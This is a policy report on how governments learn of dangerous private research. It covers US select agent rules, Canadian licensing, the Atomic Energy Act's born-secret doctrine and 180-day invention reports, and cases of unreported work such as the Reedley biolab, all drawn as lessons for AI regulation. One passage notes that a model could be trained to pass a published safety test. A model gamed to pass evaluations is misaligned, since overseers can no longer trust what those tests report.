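The US did not always regulate possession. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man, obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and Anderson-Samways and Acharya trace the first select agent rules to his case. A 1996 anti-terrorism law required the health department to list dangerous pathogens and control their transfer, which fitted a case where the bacteria had come by post.

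The law applied only when a pathogen left the building, so a laboratory that already had one in its freezer, or had collected its own strain, could keep it without telling anyone. Kwon and Casper see much the same defect in AI rules. When somebody killed five people in autumn 2001 by posting anthrax spores to journalists and senators, the government had no complete register of who held the bacterium.

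Congress responded with the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002. *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002), published in the Federal Register that December, set out the first rules under the Act. They extended control to possession and use, and introduced the registration, background checks and written plans that laboratories still face. The US began regulating possession six years after it began regulating transfers, and only after a lethal attack.

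### The trouble with a list

A list works well for pathogens whose dangers scientists already understand. Anthrax is clearly dangerous and known measures contain it, so nobody needs to debate whether a laboratory that holds it should register. A list also keeps the programme small, because laboratories that study only unlisted pathogens, such as common cold viruses, do not have to register.

The programme covers only listed pathogens, including genetically modified versions of them. It generally does not cover an unlisted pathogen that a laboratory makes more dangerous. For example, the list includes SARS-CoV-2, the virus behind COVID-19, only in hybrids with the dangerous features of the earlier SARS virus. A privately funded laboratory that made SARS-CoV-2 spread faster by some other method would not have to notify the programme.

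The list also changes slowly. The original SARS virus caused outbreaks in 2003, but the rules did not require laboratories to report that they held it until December 2012. Laboratories that weren't yet registered had until April 2013 to meet the other requirements. If holding the virus counts as the dangerous act, the required report from a laboratory that had kept it since 2003 came about nine years after the act. Officials have also removed three species of *Brucella*, which infect livestock and people, from the list, though these were the agents that CDC-supervised laboratories most often registered in 2024.

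Deciding whether a microbe is on the list can be hard because biologists disagree about where one species ends and another begins. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite thirteen documented cases, up to 2016, in which such doubts led to microbial collections being destroyed.

An alternative to listing pathogens by name is to regulate dangerous properties. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, considered whether officials could predict a pathogen's danger from its genetic sequence. It concluded that predictions good enough for regulation were decades away, perhaps more than a century. A pathogen's danger depends on its host and surroundings, and on factors such as whether a vaccine exists, which cannot be determined from its sequence. The committee thought officials could at least keep a database of "sequences of concern" and flag them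 for caution. It also warned that a tool able to predict a pathogen's danger would help people design a worse one. The committee's timetable predates today's AI models of DNA and proteins and now looks doubtful, but its warning has become more relevant.

Later reviews suggested that the programme at least explore a more risk-based approach. As of 2023 little had changed. One former official told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that CDC staff feared they lacked the expertise for such an approach, and that the agency feared liability if it misjudged a risk. With a checklist, the agency can blame the laboratory for not following it.

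### Canada's licence

Canada also has a list, but its licence covers far more than the listed agents. According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, a laboratory needs a federal licence for "controlled activities" with human pathogens or toxins, which include producing, storing, importing and disposing of them. The most tightly regulated agents account for only 0.2% of the regulated work. To get a licence, an applicant that does research must submit a plan for managing biosafety and security risks, including the risk that the results could help someone cause harm.

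A Canadian laboratory that engineers a new pathogen already has a licence and a plan, while an American one may have neither. The Canadian laboratory must also tell its licence holder and biological safety officer about any work that could make a human pathogen more virulent or easier to spread. On this account, the Canadian government learns early that a laboratory exists and how it intends to manage risk, but not necessarily that a particular experiment is about to begin. The system relies on the laboratory to recognise a dangerous project. Anderson-Samways and Acharya rate the Canadian system above the US one, though they base this mainly on official documents, one scientific article and an interviewee who had never worked in Canada.

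Britain's rules on genetically modified organisms come closer to requiring notice for each type of work, because a laboratory must submit a risk assessment before it modifies a pathogen. They don't seem to cover experiments that make a virus more dangerous without genetic engineering, for example by passing it repeatedly from one animal to another.

### Privately funded work after the May 2025 order

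The US has rules for engineered pathogens that are not on the list, but they have mostly applied to federally funded research. A university with a government grant had to have risky projects reviewed, while a company spending its own money did not. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* confirms that federal policies before 2025 did not cover research without federal funding.

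President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, aimed to change this. It focused on "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen spread more easily, infect new hosts or cause worse disease. Section 5 gave the White House science office 180 days, until about the start of November 2025, to develop and implement a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" such work done without federal money. The order also called for a system through which institutions would report this research. According to the law firm Akin's *Trump Executive Order Tracker*, the system was to include private work as far as the law allowed.

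The policy that followed in July 2026 bans federally supported research of this kind. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes it as shifting its focus from a limited list of pathogens to the likely consequences of the research. It offers much less for privately funded work. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes its promise that an interagency working group will explore further regulation or legislation. The promise came more than eight months after the deadline for an actual strategy. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the federal ban was too broad and would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

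A rule on synthetic DNA has the same limit. Many laboratories order DNA from commercial suppliers, so a supplier that checks its orders can spot someone trying to assemble a pathogen before the work begins. In November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more genetic letters, verify their customers and report suspicious orders. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that privately funded laboratories can still buy elsewhere. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market, but neither has become law.

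As of late 2026, a private laboratory must register if it holds a listed agent, whoever pays for the work. If it engineers an unlisted pathogen with its own money, neither the select agent rules nor the new federal policies require it to tell the government first. The order identified this gap, but an order can attach conditions to federal grants much more easily than impose duties on people who receive none.

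### What the IAPS study concluded

Anderson-Samways and Acharya wrote *Catching bugs* to see what the programme could teach AI regulators. They reviewed the published evidence and interviewed three former CDC officials with years or decades of experience with the programme. One of the officials had since moved to a laboratory that the programme inspects. Two of the three also checked the draft.

The study concludes that the programme works for known hazards but handles new ones badly. As evidence that it works, the study cites the refused experiments, the registrations that officials have suspended or revoked, and the interviewees, who all thought registration effective. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because former inspectors are likely to think well of inspection and nobody can count the accidents that registration prevented. The study also compares the programme with a time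 when the country had no national rules. If the programme dates from 2003, that comparison ignores the transfer controls of the late 1990s. The claim that the programme handles new hazards badly is better supported, because anyone can check it against the text of Part 73.

The study argues that the programme shows US law can require a licence for research itself, long before there is a product, without burdening low-risk work. To avoid that burden in AI, it would limit any licence to the riskiest models. It also argues that the programme shows the government can hire competent inspectors. Most have advanced degrees, though one interviewee complained that some arrive straight from university and get five days of training. The study concedes that AI experts would be harder to recruit, given what companies pay them.

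The study recommends combining checklists for known dangers with case-by-case judgement for uncertain ones, much as Canada does. But people can prepare for checklists. In a survey of about 2,250 violations of the select agent rules, unannounced inspections found more of the serious ones than scheduled visits did. An AI company could similarly train a model to pass a published safety test, so the study suggests keeping such tests secret and changing them often.

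The list itself is the hardest part to apply to AI. Scientists usually know that a pathogen is dangerous because it has already made people or animals ill, whereas a new AI model has no history when its training ends. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest borrowing the idea of sequences of concern. Regulators would record the behaviour or training methods that preceded dangerous abilities in earlier models, and treat their reappearance as a warning. If that does not give a usable estimate of risk, they think it may be necessary to slow or pause development until better methods exist.

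## Does the Atomic Energy Act make private researchers report dangerous discoveries?

The Atomic Energy Act makes private researchers report only some dangerous discoveries, and usually after the fact. It forbids people to pass on certain nuclear secrets, including ones they worked out themselves, but this doesn't alert the government to a researcher who stays silent. Section 151(c) does require people to report nuclear inventions within 180 days, but it doesn't make them stop work while officials read the report.

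### What counts as Restricted Data

The Act defines Restricted Data as "all data" on three subjects: designing, making or using atomic weapons; producing special nuclear material; and using that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has already released. Special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes that split most readily, and similar substances.

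Nuclear data is secret without an official having to decide that it is, unlike most government secrets. According to Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of his book on government secrecy, officials can release information from this category but cannot add to it. That is why the doctrine is called "born secret" or "born classified", though the Act uses neither phrase. For other information, the House Committee on Government Operations noted in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that the executive order then in force barred officials from classifying private research that did not draw on classified information, unless the government acquired a property interest in it.

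Section 142 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, sets the rules for release. It required the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme after the war, to release any data that it could publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The Department of Energy now does this job. It needs the Defense Department's agreement for data on the military use of weapons, and the President settles disputes. Some of that data moves into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name.

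The Commission often removed whole subjects from classification. In August 1948 it released all mathematics and instrumentation, along with physical and biological research that did not involve fission, weapons or the heaviest elements. Later work in a released subject was unclassified from the start.

A 1998 regulation allows officials to classify new findings in a subject they have already released, provided the findings have not spread widely. Only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and they must do so personally and in writing. That requirement fits awkwardly with the idea that the data was secret all along, but it at least gives a private researcher a definite decision to look for.

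### Why Congress wrote it this way

The doctrine grew out of wartime secrecy. American physicists agreed among themselves in 1940 to stop publishing work on fission that might help Germany, and the Army later imposed much stricter secrecy on the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that the leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing in American and British journals. He concluded from this that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

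Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the postwar law, in December 1945, would have let basic science circulate freely and restricted only related technical information. Over the next four months his committee moved towards tighter control. News broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada, and senators heard that the Espionage Act was too weak to protect technical secrets. They also gave up trying to separate science from technique. The 1946 Act put both in one restricted category, which matched existing practice, since all the wartime project's technical information was already secret.

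By 1953 companies wanted to build power reactors, and the American monopoly on atomic weapons had ended. The 1954 Act let industry see some Restricted Data under security rules. It also loosened the test for releasing such data, which in 1946 had required that publication not "adversely" affect national security. But it kept the broad definition of Restricted Data almost unchanged.

Several witnesses told Congress in the 1950s that the born secret rule was a mistake. Oscar Ruebhausen, a New York lawyer, wanted atomic data to be "born free" unless it fell into a specific secret category. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, complained that researchers outside the Atomic Energy Commission didn't dare publish an original thought because they couldn't tell what officials had released. A 1956 panel on peaceful uses of atomic energy recommended keeping the rule only for weapons.

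### A ban on sharing is not a duty to report

Suppose a physicist working alone at home finds a cheap way to enrich uranium. The Act forbids her to pass the method to people without authority to receive it. If she locks her notes in a drawer, she obeys that rule, and the Department of Energy does not know about her discovery. Department witnesses told the House committee in 1980 that the Act did not prohibit possessing Restricted Data. The committee also understood them to mean that private citizens who thought they might have some could not be required to submit it for clearance.

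A secrecy rule can still bring a discovery to officials' attention, because someone who wants to publish or sell it may ask them whether that is allowed. But this depends on the person knowing the rule and wanting to share the discovery. A company that used a discovery only in-house would have much less reason to ask, and in-house use of AI models is what worries METR.

### The 180-day report

Section 151(c) is much closer to a notification rule. In the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, it covers "any invention or discovery" useful for producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy. Whoever makes one must send the government a complete description within 180 days after "such person first discovers or first has reason to believe" that it is useful in that way. The inventor need not report if a patent application describing the invention is filed within the same period.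 The Patent Office must then notify the nuclear authorities and give them access to the application. Officials must generally keep both reports and applications confidential, which should reassure inventors worried about trade secrets.

The congressional committees behind the 1954 Act said they wanted to keep the Commission "fully and currently aware of all technology" in the field. In 1961, Congress extended the reporting deadline from 90 to 180 days and removed separate clauses on weapons, probably because the general wording already covered them.

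The duty to report depends on whether an invention or discovery is useful, not whether it is dangerous, so an inventor must report a better reactor component as well as a better bomb. But the duty begins only with an invention or discovery, so a company could spend years looking for a new enrichment method without having to tell the government, as long as it had not yet found anything useful.

The Act also sets no review deadline or default rule, because the government has nothing to approve. If the physicist realises on 1 March 2027 that her method would enrich uranium, her report is due on 28 August. If she builds a working device on 1 April and reports on the last day, the lead time is −149 days. She could report earlier, but the law guarantees no lead time.

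Evidence that the duty matters in practice is hard to find. The House committee's account of atomic secrecy describes the six-month report and gives figures for other things, but not for the number of reports received. When the government went to court in 1979 to stop a magazine from describing the hydrogen bomb, it relied on the Act's ban on communicating Restricted Data, not on section 151(c). That may be because an article compiled by a journalist is not obviously an invention or discovery. If the duty covers only inventions and discoveries, that would also explain how department witnesses could say that private citizens need not submit their data while the Act requires inventors to file reports.

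The patent route has left more of a record. A separate law, the Invention Secrecy Act, lets the government order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. In 1979 the Department of Energy sponsored the renewal of 1,117 such orders, of which 924 covered inventions from its own programmes, 117 came from requests by foreign governments, and 76 covered privately owned applications. The orders on private applications had lasted 11 years on average. The department's predecessor had given the Patent Office a list of subjects it wanted to see, from laser fusion to sterilising food with radioactive sources. By reading patent applications, an agency can learn of inventions even if the inventors don't know about section 151(c).

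But this works only if the inventor wants a patent, and the Act removes that incentive for the most dangerous inventions. Nobody can patent an invention useful solely in an atomic weapon, though its inventor must still report it and can apply for an award. An inventor whose work has civilian uses can get a patent but risks a secrecy order by applying.

### Permits for information and licences for material

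The Commission also learned about private work through its access permit programme, which began in April 1955. The programme let companies see Restricted Data useful for civilian purposes if they followed the Commission's security rules. This gave officials a list of interested companies and some control over what they did, but companies that wanted nothing from the government did not have to apply.

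In 1960, several American companies became interested in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate its isotopes. Officials feared that centrifuges would allow small, cheap plants that were easy to hide. Atomic Energy Commission staff first proposed that companies receiving classified centrifuge data should hand over all the technical data they produced, but then noticed that a company working without government data would escape the rule. The revised regulation of April 1961 therefore applied whether or not a company wanted the Commission's information. This made the permit something like a notification rule, but the Commission had extended it by regulation, without clear support in the text of the Act.

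Licensing special nuclear material is a more reliable control. The 1946 Act reserved ownership of this material to the government. Private companies can now hold it, but they generally need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission first. As with the select agent rules, the duty depends on possessing the material, and an applicant who hears nothing may not proceed. A physicist who keeps her notes private still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium to make a bomb, so officials have a second chance to find out about her.

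The House committee's report quotes the journalist William Sweet, who makes a similar point about the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty tried to control bomb materials rather than knowledge, which in effect conceded that the basic knowledge was already public. Controlling materials works less well when a discovery makes them easier to produce. Someone with a good enough centrifuge or laser method could enrich their own uranium instead of buying it enriched from a licensed supplier. For these technologies, early knowledge of the research matters much more.

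### How officials learned of private work

In the centrifuge case, the companies had come forward themselves by applying for permits. By 1964 the Commission's own contractors were so far ahead of private industry that it seemed prudent to cut off companies' access to government data. Quist reports that in the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four companies with permits to stop their research, and all four complied. Officials knew from the permits whom to ask, but they could not have used them to find a company that had never applied.

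KMS Industries, a research company in Michigan, also approached the government. In late 1969 it consulted the Commission about firing powerful lasers at pellets of fusion fuel to heat them until they released energy. The aim was controlled fusion, but the physics could also apply to hydrogen bomb design. The Commission had no regulation to cover the work, so it reused a method from the 1950s, a contract that provided no money but gave the Commission a legal basis for controlling the information. KMS was already exploring the idea when it made contact, so if that research counts as the dangerous act, the notice came after the act had begun.

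A later patent case shows how the two systems interacted. Keith Brueckner, a physicist associated with KMS, applied in July 1970 for a patent on fuel pellets for controlled fusion. The government imposed a secrecy order 95 days later and lifted it in October 1974. The Patent Office then refused the patent because it considered the pellet useful only in an atomic weapon. The Department of Energy took Brueckner's side, and in June 1980 an appeals court reversed the refusal because the pellet had other uses.

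On 26 June 2001 the Secretary of Energy determined that certain private information about SILEX, a process that separates isotopes by exciting them with lasers, was Restricted Data. Quist identifies this as the first such decision under the 1998 regulation, but does not record how the department heard of the work. The department probably already knew about it, because the process came from an Australian company and the US had signed an agreement with Australia about the technology in 1999.

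These cases can't show how often the system fails, because a researcher who told nobody would not appear in them. But they suggest that the government depended heavily on companies wanting something from it, such as data, legal certainty or a patent.

### The *Progressive* case

In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, refused a similar government request.

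Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no scientific standing, wanted to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. He used published material and conversations with government scientists, and said that all the information he described was already lawfully public. The magazine wanted to show readers that official secrecy gave them a false sense of security. Officials learned of the article because the Department of Energy received a copy to check for accuracy.

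| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 27 February 1979 | The department receives the article |
| 1 March | Its general counsel telephones the editors and asks them not to publish |
| 9 March | A federal court temporarily blocks publication |
| 26 March | Judge Robert Warren issues a preliminary injunction |
| 2 July | The Supreme Court declines to order a faster appeal |
| 27 August | Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer, sends a letter on bomb design to three members of Congress and several newspapers |
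| 13 September | The federal appeals court hears arguments |
| 15 September | A judge in California bars a Berkeley student newspaper from printing Hansen's letter |
| 16 September | The *Madison Press Connection*, another newspaper, prints it |
| 17 September | The government abandons both cases |

Before going to court, the department offered to let the magazine publish if it cut and rewrote parts of the article, but the editors insisted on printing all of it. In court, the government relied on two sections of the Act. One makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with reason to believe that the data will be used to injure the US or help a foreign nation. The other lets a court stop someone who is about to break the Act.

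American courts are very reluctant to block publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice White, who voted with the majority, stressed that Congress had not authorised such an order. In the magazine's case, the government argued that Congress had authorised one in the Atomic Energy Act. The magazine replied that the Act did not mention publication and banned far too much speech.

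The other main dispute was whether the information was still secret. The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find it. The government conceded that some of it was public but said that Morland had combined scattered facts into something new, and that even his own original work was secret from the moment he produced it. If that argument is right, a writer can create secret information from public sources alone.

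Judge Warren largely sided with the government. He could not find some of the article's ideas in public sources, and he held that the Act covered publication and was not too vague. He did not think the article would let just anybody build a hydrogen bomb, since that takes a large industrial base and skilled scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys". He compared publication to revealing troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had long suggested a government could prevent.

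The case ended before the appeals court could rule because a newspaper printed Hansen's letter, which contained much the same information, and there was nothing left to protect. The final settlement in September 1980 released about 95% of the secret court papers, and the government said it would not prosecute anyone. Warren refused to remove his orders from the record, and the magazine's side had to pay its own legal costs of about $250,000.

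The only ruling is therefore a preliminary one by a single trial judge, who accepted the government's case without expressly deciding whether the born secret doctrine is valid. No higher court has ruled on whether the Constitution allows the government to silence a person who never had access to secret files, or on how widely information must circulate before it stops being Restricted Data. Earlier reported prosecutions under the same section all involved espionage, so they did not settle these questions either.

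Going to court also helped to confirm the secret, much as the missing physics papers had given outsiders a clue in 1942. Harold Brown, the Defense Secretary, said in an affidavit that the article was broadly correct about how a hydrogen bomb works. Department rules normally barred its experts from confirming or denying such articles. Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained about the confirmation in a letter to a senator. The department classified their letter and did not release it until the day before a congressional hearing in March 1980.

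### Did Congress mean to cover private ideas?

The House committee examined this question after the case, and its report includes a history of the doctrine by Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian. Hewlett found that the Commission had always treated the law as covering private ideas, even those in the mind of somebody working at home, but had avoided testing that view. In the 1950s the Commission dealt with private companies only through contracts and permits, so it never had to apply the law to a researcher with no ties to the government.

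The Commission's strongest evidence is the text, since "all data" has no exception for private work. In 1947 the Attorney General saw "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover it, but he suggested adding words to make this clear, and Congress did not. In 1946 Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, had warned senators that the Espionage Act did not stop people from passing on militarily useful information that they had discovered themselves. Senators had therefore heard of the gap, but his testimony doesn't show that they meant to fill it, because they were mostly worried about secrets leaking from the wartime project.

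Lawyers raised serious doubts when the Commission tried to write its view into a regulation. The proposed Part 26, which staff drafted in 1964, would have required a permit to share privately generated Restricted Data. Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, thought that Congress would have been explicit if it had meant to take such a drastic step. He pointed out that the relevant sections dealt mostly with contractors, licensees and information received through authorised activities. Franklin Parks, the Commission's lawyer, admitted that these arguments had "substantial merit" but said they left out the fear of losing the bomb's secret that had shaped the 1946 Act.

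The Justice Department eventually accepted the draft on condition that it drop specific references to criminal sanctions. The New York City Bar Association rejected it, arguing that Congress had never considered private data, because private research of any military importance began only after 1954, and that the proposal violated free speech. Harold Green, a law professor who had worked for the Commission, accepted the Commission's authority under the Act but questioned whether the rule was constitutional or practical. The commissioners shelved Part 26 in January 1969, months before KMS brought them the kind of problem it was meant to solve.

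The Act's text gives the government a reasonable argument, but the Commission drafted the rule for five years and never issued it, which suggests that it was not confident of winning. Even Part 26 would have controlled only the sharing of information, so a researcher who kept a discovery private would have had no new duty to tell anyone.

The House committee reserved judgement in December 1980 because it had not yet received the newly released court papers. Paul McCloskey, a Republican member, thought the law had become a way to intimidate scientists, because the government maintained the threat of prosecution while apparently doubting that it could win. He introduced a bill to exclude lawfully published information from Restricted Data and to punish private citizens only if they specifically intended to injure the US or help a foreign nation. Congress has not changed the definition of Restricted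 Data, which still begins with "all data".

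## How long has risky work gone unseen when someone broke the rules?

In the best-documented cases, risky work went unseen for one to eleven years, and federal inspectors seldom exposed it. The rules should bring much earlier notice of some kinds of work, provided people follow them.

| Declared work | Dangerous act | Lead time on paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human trial of an unapproved drug | First dose | At least 30 days, unless the FDA lets the study start sooner |
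| Work with a listed pathogen | Taking possession | However long registration takes, which in recent cases ran from under a year to at least four |
| Privately funded work on an unlisted pathogen | Making or altering it | None, because there is generally no duty to tell anyone |
| Nuclear invention | The discovery | As low as −180 days |

The nuclear figure assumes that the inventor sees the use at once and reports on the last permitted day.

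The lag in each case below is the time from the first known dangerous act to the day a public authority learned of it. A lag of two years is a lead time of minus two years. Some starting dates are uncertain, and in one case it is doubtful that anyone had a duty to notify.

### Herpes injections in hotel rooms

William Halford, a microbiologist at Southern Illinois University, made an experimental vaccine from a live, weakened herpes virus. He fell ill with cancer in 2011 and reasoned that he might not live long enough to go through the FDA, which would take years. KFF Health News' *Desperate Quest For Herpes Cure Launched ‘Rogue’ Trial* and later articles from the same newsroom describe what he did without FDA oversight.

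| When | What Halford did | Did the IND rule apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 2011 | Injected himself more than two dozen times | Arguably, since an experiment on one person is enough |
| Summer and autumn 2013 | Injected at least eight patients in Illinois hotel rooms | Yes |
| April to August 2016 | Ran a 20-person trial in a house on the Caribbean island of St Kitts | Not to the trial itself, according to the FDA, though the agency could police the export of an unapproved vaccine |
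| After the trial | Gave booster shots to a participant in Springfield, Illinois | Yes |

The hotel injections are the clearest breach. KFF Health News' *Years Before Heading Offshore, Herpes Researcher Experimented On People In U.S.* relies mainly on emails between Halford and his patients. Halford was not a physician and did not get the written consent that federal law requires. In September 2013 he told the group that their dose was thirty to forty times what others had received in August. One man, who carried a different type of herpes from the one in the vaccine, later reported a burning rash and a blister. Halford replied that he might have to reconsider whether the vaccine strain could reactivate.

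The 2016 trial was hardly a secret, although Halford wrote that it would be "suicide" to become too public about his methods. He blogged about injecting himself and admitted in the consent forms that he was flouting FDA rules. His company announced a "stunning reduction in herpes symptoms" in a news release of 17 October 2016, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Investigation*. Reviewers at a scientific journal raised the lack of ethics oversight when they rejected his paper that December. The university says it learned of the trial in October 2016, but its officials still attended a press conference about a large investment in the company the following April.

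No government inquiry was publicly known until journalists began asking questions in August 2017, two months after Halford's death. The Department of Health and Human Services then demanded an explanation from the university. The 2013 injections became public that autumn, just over four years after they took place. Around the same time, one of the hotel patients reported his side effects to the FDA.

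The university found "serious noncompliance" and later acknowledged that Halford had broken US law. KFF Health News' *FDA Launches Criminal Investigation Into Unauthorized Herpes Vaccine Research* reported in April 2018 that FDA agents were looking into who had helped him. The FDA would neither confirm nor deny this to CNN (2018). No charges appear to have followed.

### COVID-19 trials without a filing

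FDA inspectors sometimes document unfiled trials. *FDA issues Warning Letter for not complying with Clinical Trial Rules* describes an inspection between 24 February and 3 March 2021 of a sponsor that had run two studies of COVID-19 treatments. The FDA's sanction for failing to submit INDs was a warning letter. COVID-19 appeared at the end of 2019, so the studies had gone unseen for at most about fourteen months, and perhaps much less. Inspectors can visit only trials they have heard of, so a complaint, a publication or an entry in a public trial registry had probably alerted the agency before the inspection.

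A sponsor may also fail to file because it doesn't think of its product as a drug. CIOPharma reproduces a similar letter that the FDA sent about a study of Livionex Dental Gel. In it, FDA staff explained that whether a product is legally a drug depends on what its maker intends it to do. A company that thinks it is selling something like toothpaste might not realize it has to file.

### Infections at Texas A&M

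In February 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught *Brucella* after helping to clean a chamber used to expose animals to airborne bacteria. Doctors diagnosed her that April. *Brucella* was on the select agent list and the university was registered, so it had to report the exposure immediately. It did not tell the CDC for about fourteen months, until April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Texas, had used the state's public records law to request the university's accident files.

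The group then obtained records about three more workers whose blood tests suggested exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever, another listed agent. The university had not reported these cases either. The CDC stopped the university's *Brucella* work in April 2007 and all its select agent work at the end of June. In early 2008 the university paid $1 million to settle the matter.

The rule clearly applied here, and university staff knew that their colleague, who recovered, had been ill.

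### Smallpox and anthrax that nobody knew they had

On 1 July 2014, FDA scientists clearing out a laboratory on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland found vials labelled "variola", the name of the smallpox virus, in a cold storage room. The vials dated from around the 1950s, and the CDC grew live virus from two of them. The possession rule took effect in 2003, so the vials had been in breach of it for about eleven years. NIH then searched its other laboratories and found more forgotten agents, including ricin. Nobody appears to have faced a penalty.

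The Army made a different mistake at Dugway Proving Ground, a test site in Utah. Its staff used radiation to kill anthrax spores and shipped them to other laboratories as harmless samples, which needed no authorisation. The radiation did not always work. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland told the CDC that it had grown live anthrax from one of these samples. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later counted 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors. The earliest was in January 2004, more than eleven years before the discovery. The Army suspended work with such agents at several of its laboratories, and its investigators recommended that commanders consider disciplining twelve people.

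Both sites belonged to the government, but a company could just as easily lose track of a freezer or trust a faulty method for killing spores. A stricter duty to notify would not have helped, because the people responsible did not know they had anything to report. Regular inventories might have found the smallpox, and better testing of each batch might have caught the anthrax.

### The garden hose in Reedley

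In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory. Local officials obtained a warrant in March 2023 and found about a thousand genetically modified mice, poorly stored samples and stacks of medical test kits. The CDC counted at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV and tuberculosis, and one freezer was labelled "Ebola", according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026).

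The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, had previously run the business in nearby Fresno under another name. A customer who had bought faulty COVID-19 tests sued him and obtained a court order to inspect the Fresno site in mid-2022. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator* reports that the inspection found pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers. Zhu responded by moving to Reedley. An outsider had seen the material about six months before the officer noticed the hose.

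Nobody has established when the pathogens arrived. The FDA, CDC and FBI concluded that they were part of a failed attempt to make COVID-19 tests, which would put their arrival in 2020 or later. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleged in an early indictment that the company sold tests from January 2020, while the evidence at trial covered a fraud that began around August 2020. If the pathogens arrived in 2020 or later, the officer discovered them at most about three years afterward.

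Federal agencies took longer still to act. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that the FBI declined to investigate and that CDC staff hung up on local officials. The city then turned to its congressman, Jim Costa, who told the committee that he had brought in county, state and federal officials within a day of hearing about the warehouse in March 2023. The CDC told Newsweek that it had responded to local requests for help, and that it had no authority to investigate or seize samples on its own initiative.

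Zhu probably had no duty to register, because HIV and tuberculosis are not on the select agent list. The committee criticised the CDC for refusing to test samples labelled as COVID, on the grounds that SARS-CoV is a select agent. But the listed virus is the one that caused the 2003 SARS outbreaks, not the one that causes COVID-19. The "Ebola" freezer is more troubling, because that virus is on the list. According to the committee's report, quoted in Legal Insurrection (2023), the CDC had read only the English labels on a limited number of samples when it insisted there was no evidence of select agents. The federal agencies later concluded that the material posed no risk to humans. They may well be right, but nobody outside the agencies can be sure without tests of the unlabelled and coded vials.

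In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu on twelve counts covering fraud, the distribution of substandard and mislabelled medical devices, and lying to the FDA about who he was. Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, told ABC30 with some surprise that none of the counts concerned the pathogens. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) gives 14 December 2026 as the latest sentencing date, after a hearing on his request for a new trial. State health officials were still removing material from the warehouse that November, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

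### The house in Las Vegas

On 31 January 2026, police searched a Las Vegas house that Zhu owned and found refrigerators containing vials of unknown liquids. The Nevada Office of Emergency Management traced the items to California. Somebody had moved them to an unlicensed laboratory in Las Vegas, and then to the house in late 2023. They stayed in the house for about two years, while Zhu was in custody awaiting trial over the Reedley business and short-term guests rented rooms there.

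According to California Insider's *Infographic*, a house cleaner's tip led to the search. Newsday reported that police arrested the property manager but gave no immediate details of any charges. Nevada officials confirmed that the people involved had no legal authority to have the items. This does not establish whether any of the vials held a listed agent, so the registration rule may not have covered this case either.

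### Why there is no nuclear case to measure

No comparable chronology exists for the Atomic Energy Act's 180-day report. There is very little public information because the law generally keeps these reports confidential and the best-known private researchers went to the government themselves. Officials could have caught an inventor who failed to report and handled the case privately.

The absence of scandals might mean that inventors comply, that few private researchers discover anything reportable, or that nobody checks. Compliance seems the least likely to be the full explanation, because the duty is so obscure.

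### Who found out

| Case | Lag | Who exposed it | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halford's hotel injections | Just over 4 years | Patients and journalists | No known charges; Halford had died |
| Unfiled COVID-19 trials | At most 14 months | FDA inspectors, perhaps after a tip | Warning letter |
| Texas A&M infections | 14 months | A watchdog group | Suspension and a $1 million settlement |
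| NIH smallpox vials | 11 years | Scientists clearing a storage room | None known |
| Army anthrax shipments | More than 11 years | A laboratory that received a sample | Work suspended; possible discipline for twelve people |
| Reedley laboratory | At most about 3 years | A city code officer | Convictions for fraud, device offences and lying, none over the pathogens |
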